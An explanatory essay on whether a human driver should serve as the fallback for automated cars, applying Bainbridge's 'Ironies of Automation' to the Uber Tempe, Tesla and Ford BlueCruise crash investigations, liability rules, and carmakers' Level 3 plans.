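An empty robotaxi has to handle its own failures, while a Level 3 car can signal the person at the wheel to take over. This adds safety only if the person is able to take over when signaled.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against relying on a person in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies to cars too. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator then spends most of the time watching and takes over when something goes wrong.

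People are bad at monitoring when almost nothing happens. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. Operators also lose skills they do not use, so the better the automation works, the less able they are to take over from it. A takeover demands more skill than normal operation, because something is usually already wrong. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act within seconds has no time for this and knows very little about what is going on.

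If all this holds for cars, the car asks the driver to take over when driving is hardest and the driver is least prepared. The difficulty of staying attentive while monitoring the system mainly affects Level 2, because a Level 3 car sounds an alarm, which is the remedy Bainbridge proposed for lapses of attention. But she also asked who would notice if the alarm failed. In a Level 3 car, perhaps nobody would, because the driver may be watching a film.

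### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental ADS, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator had instructions to watch the road and to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened.

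| Time before impact | Speed | What the ADS did | Where the operator looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Down |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Detected an unknown object by lidar and predicted that it would stay still | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Down |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Classified her as a bicycle | Down |
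| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Classified her as an unknown object and planned to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Down, then up |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Up |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Switched off because the operator turned the wheel | Up |

The car first detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in about 30 metres. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not recognise that she was crossing. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

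Uber had added the one-second pause so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in during that second. But the car gave her no signal when the pause began. Even after the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. If the car had braked at 7 m/s², the software's limit, as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit the woman at roughly 30 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

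The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.

The crash supports Bainbridge's claim that people supervise automation badly, but not her half-hour limit on attention. The ADS had been driving for only 19 minutes, and the operator had looked away for long periods throughout the trip. Uber had cameras in the cabin but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also reduced the crew from two operators to one and disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the ADS was active. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

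### Autopilot and BlueCruise

Private drivers have made the same mistake with driver assistance. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. He had probably been playing a game on his phone, and the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) lists this crash, along with crashes in Culver City and Delray Beach, as an example of drivers relying too much on automation.

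In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. NHTSA opened a new investigation four months later, after more crashes of cars with the updated software. According to the news site ArcaMax, the agency is also investigating how Tesla's more capable assistance system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility, following several crashes and at least one death.

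The most detailed recent findings concern BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at night and killed three people. One was travelling at 120 km/h in San Antonio, and the other at 116 km/h through roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 72 km/h. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the impacts.

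A camera in each car monitored the driver's gaze and triggered a warning if the driver looked away for five seconds, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. Shortly before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked up from the navigation screen for no more than 0.4 seconds. If a glance that short resets the timer, a driver who alternates 4.9 seconds of looking away with 0.4-second glances at the road can spend more than 90% of the trip looking elsewhere without a warning.

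In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but an image from the same camera suggests she was holding a phone in her line of sight. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was around twice the legal limit.

Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), because the sensors could mistake signs or bridges for cars. The owner's manual did not mention this. Emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to react reliably to a stationary car at night at such speeds. Like Uber, Ford had reduced false alarms by leaving some of the most dangerous situations to a driver who might not be watching the road.

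The NTSB recommended that Ford's driver monitoring add up short glances away from the road and recognise a phone held in front of the driver's eyes. It also wants emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is active. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, Ford told Reuters that it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk. NHTSA, which unlike the NTSB can order a recall, was still investigating BlueCruise when the NTSB published its findings.

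These investigations show how supervision fails, but crash rates are better evidence of how often it fails. According to the NTSB, a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The Level 2 systems did not lower the crash rate, but the study did not find that they made driving more dangerous. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

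### Lost practice and hard moments

Bainbridge's claim about lost skills is harder to apply to drivers. She was writing about operators who seldom control a plant by hand. A driver whose ADS works only on motorways still has to drive to the motorway, and so will probably keep everyday skills but get less practice at high speeds.

She will also get very little of the takeover practice that made people faster in experiments. People who learn to drive in highly automated cars may be even worse off. Bainbridge worried similarly about future operators who had never run a plant manually, and concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training. Private drivers generally don't practise rare emergencies in simulators as pilots do.

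Whether a takeover request comes at a hard moment depends on the reason for it. The end of a motorway is predictable, and the road there may be empty. When a sensor fails in heavy rain, the driver has to take over in conditions that are difficult for her too.

Bainbridge thought manual takeover could work if the process could safely wait several minutes while the operator found out what was happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. UN Regulation No. 157 gives a driver ten seconds to take over, which is much closer to the second case. By Bainbridge's standard, a Level 3 car should therefore handle everything urgent itself and ask the driver to do only what can wait.

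### Why there is so little evidence on Level 3

The people in Tempe, Mountain View, San Antonio and Philadelphia were all supposed to be watching the road. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so these crashes cannot show how safe Level 3 is. They even provide one argument for Level 3, because if people are going to use their phones anyway, a car designed for that is safer than one that depends on their attention. But a Level 3 driver who has ignored the road for half an hour knows less about the traffic than someone who glances up every few seconds.

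There is very little public crash data on Level 3 because few people bought the cars and the systems worked on only a small part of most trips. If 10,000 cars each covered 1,000 miles a year with the ADS active, they would need more than 27 years to reach the 275 million miles without a death that the RAND calculation requires.

Manufacturers do not always know that their cars have crashed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum almost two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. Both cars could transmit data, but Ford's data programmes did not send direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment.

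### The case for keeping the driver

The best argument for a human fallback is that it makes limited systems useful. An ADS that can drive only on motorways in good weather could still give a commuter an hour a day to read. Without a driver to take over, the same car would have to stop at the last exit. Waiting for a system that can handle every street in any weather would delay that benefit by years, and possibly some safety benefits too.

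Planned handovers also avoid much of Bainbridge's criticism. If the car announces the end of the motorway ten minutes in advance, the driver can put her work away and watch the traffic for a while before she takes the wheel. This is more like the plant operators' early arrival than an emergency.

If she does not respond, the car brings itself to an MRC. Bainbridge likewise recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Stopping a car is simple but can be dangerous on a motorway, so an MRC reduces the danger from a sleeping driver but does not remove it. It also does not protect against a driver who responds quickly but badly. Once she has taken the wheel, nothing may trigger a stop, even if she is about to change lanes into another vehicle.

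Whether the driver should be the fallback therefore depends on what she is needed for. If the car cannot avoid a collision without her, Bainbridge's objection applies in full. If it can reach a reasonably safe place on its own, she is needed mainly to continue the trip. For example, a motorway system could drive to a service area and park if she is still asleep before her exit. That would make it Level 4 within its ODD, even though she normally drives after the exit.

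This would require more of the software than stopping in the lane, but perhaps not a different class of technology. Christoph Stiller, who studies automated driving at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, considers private cars at Level 3 and robotaxis at Level 4 about equally demanding technically. The German news agency dpa quotes him in *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht*.

### Where each option puts the risk and the liability

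| Option | Who watches the road | Main danger | Who usually answers for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 with strict monitoring | The driver | She stops paying attention and the monitor misses it | The driver, sometimes together with the manufacturer |
| Level 3 | The ADS, until the driver takes over | The ADS misses its own limit, or she takes over badly | The manufacturer while the ADS drives, the driver afterwards |
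| Level 4 | The ADS | It makes an error or stops in a dangerous place, and nobody on board can correct it | The manufacturer or the company running the service |

Strict monitoring would make Level 2 safer. A system that added up short glances could have warned the San Antonio driver earlier. But monitoring can only enforce the outward signs of attention. Bainbridge described plants that made operators keep a log to ensure they watched the instruments, and noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A driver can likewise look at the road without noticing what is on it.

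Making the car a better fallback for the human may help more. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to have emergency braking that avoids a stationary car at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and at least activates at up to 90 mph (145 km/h). The NTSB calculated that if a car travelling at 74 mph, about the speed in San Antonio, began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the stationary car at 39 mph. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%.

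Level 4 removes the handover, although robotaxi companies still employ remote assistants. Robotaxis now provide evidence of driving without a human fallback on board. According to dpa, Waymo carries out more than 500,000 passenger trips a week, and Stiller considers robotaxis much safer than comparable cars with human drivers. However, robotaxis operate in selected areas under company supervision, so their record does not show how a private Level 4 car would perform elsewhere.

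Liability is more complicated in some countries than the table suggests. In Germany, for example, the car's registered keeper is liable to the victims even if the ADS was driving, and the keeper's insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Analysts at S&P Global wrote in April 2026 that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, but that is too simple for countries with rules like Germany's.

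At Level 2 the driver usually bears the blame. Prosecutors charged the driver in the Philadelphia crash with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday. But a manufacturer can share civil liability. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019.

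Liability is hardest to judge in the seconds after a Level 3 handover. A driver who takes the wheel five seconds before a collision is formally in control, but she may have no realistic chance of preventing it. If the law made her liable from the moment she touched the wheel, the manufacturer would have a financial reason to hand over control early. A fairer rule would also consider how much warning she had and what the car was doing when it requested the handover.

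### Why carmakers dropped Level 3 and who plans to sell it

The German carmakers that pioneered Level 3 have largely withdrawn it. F-NEWS's *Autopilot auf dem Rückzug* reports that Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot in the S-Class and EQS for at least €5,959. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and from spring 2025 at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane. BMW's system for the 7 Series cost about €6,000 and needed good visibility, slow traffic and a vehicle to follow. The revised S-Class and 7 Series of 2026 no longer offer Level 3. Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025.

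These companies gave commercial reasons. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, according to S&P Global. Stellantis cited high costs, complex validation and limited customer interest. Regulation also kept the market small, because countries had to write the UN rules for Level 3 into national law and few had done so.

Google, by contrast, decided against Level 3 about ten years ago for a safety reason. According to F-NEWS, the company had seen in test drives how long people needed before they could drive properly again, which fits the experiments on takeovers. Safety and cost are connected, though, because a manufacturer that is responsible for crashes has good reason to restrict its system to easy conditions, and customers will not pay €6,000 for something they can rarely use. The withdrawals are therefore evidence that the first Level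 3 systems were a poor product, but not that their handovers were dangerous.

Carmakers are replacing these systems with what they call "Level 2+", hands-free assistance that the driver must supervise. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reports that Mercedes-Benz received German approval in November 2026 for assisted driving from one address to another. The company plans a wider German launch in the first half of 2027. Level 2+ is cheaper to sell and leaves most of the liability with the driver. It also requires her to keep watching a car that seems to manage without her, which people did badly in Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia.

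China is moving towards Level 3. After the two conditional approvals of 2025, Volkswagen recently received a permit to test Level 3 on public roads there. Ji Xuehong, who heads a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, told 蔺 that he expected Level 3 to reach large-scale use between late 2026 and 2027. That may be optimistic, since the mandatory safety standard does not apply until July 2027.

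Several companies plan to sell eyes-off systems elsewhere from 2028. General Motors intends to start with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to the Associated Press' *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026), and Ford has announced a Level 3 system for the same year. Hyundai will begin more cautiously, with supervised systems in 2028, and may move to Level 3 later if the sensors, software and local rules allow it, according to La Opinión's *Hyundai prepara autos que podrán conducir por ti desde 2029* (2026).

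The main attraction is again commercial. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told the Associated Press that customers will pay more once a car frees up their time. He expects the 2028 systems to work at motorway speeds and on more roads than most of today's. That would solve the problem that made the first Level 3 cars hard to sell, but it would also mean handovers at higher speeds and in more varied traffic. General Motors is studying how people respond by putting hundreds of volunteers in a simulator and recording their eye movements and signs of stress. If the company published how well the volunteers took over, including the slowest and worst attempts, outsiders could start to judge whether its customers will be ready to take over when prompted.
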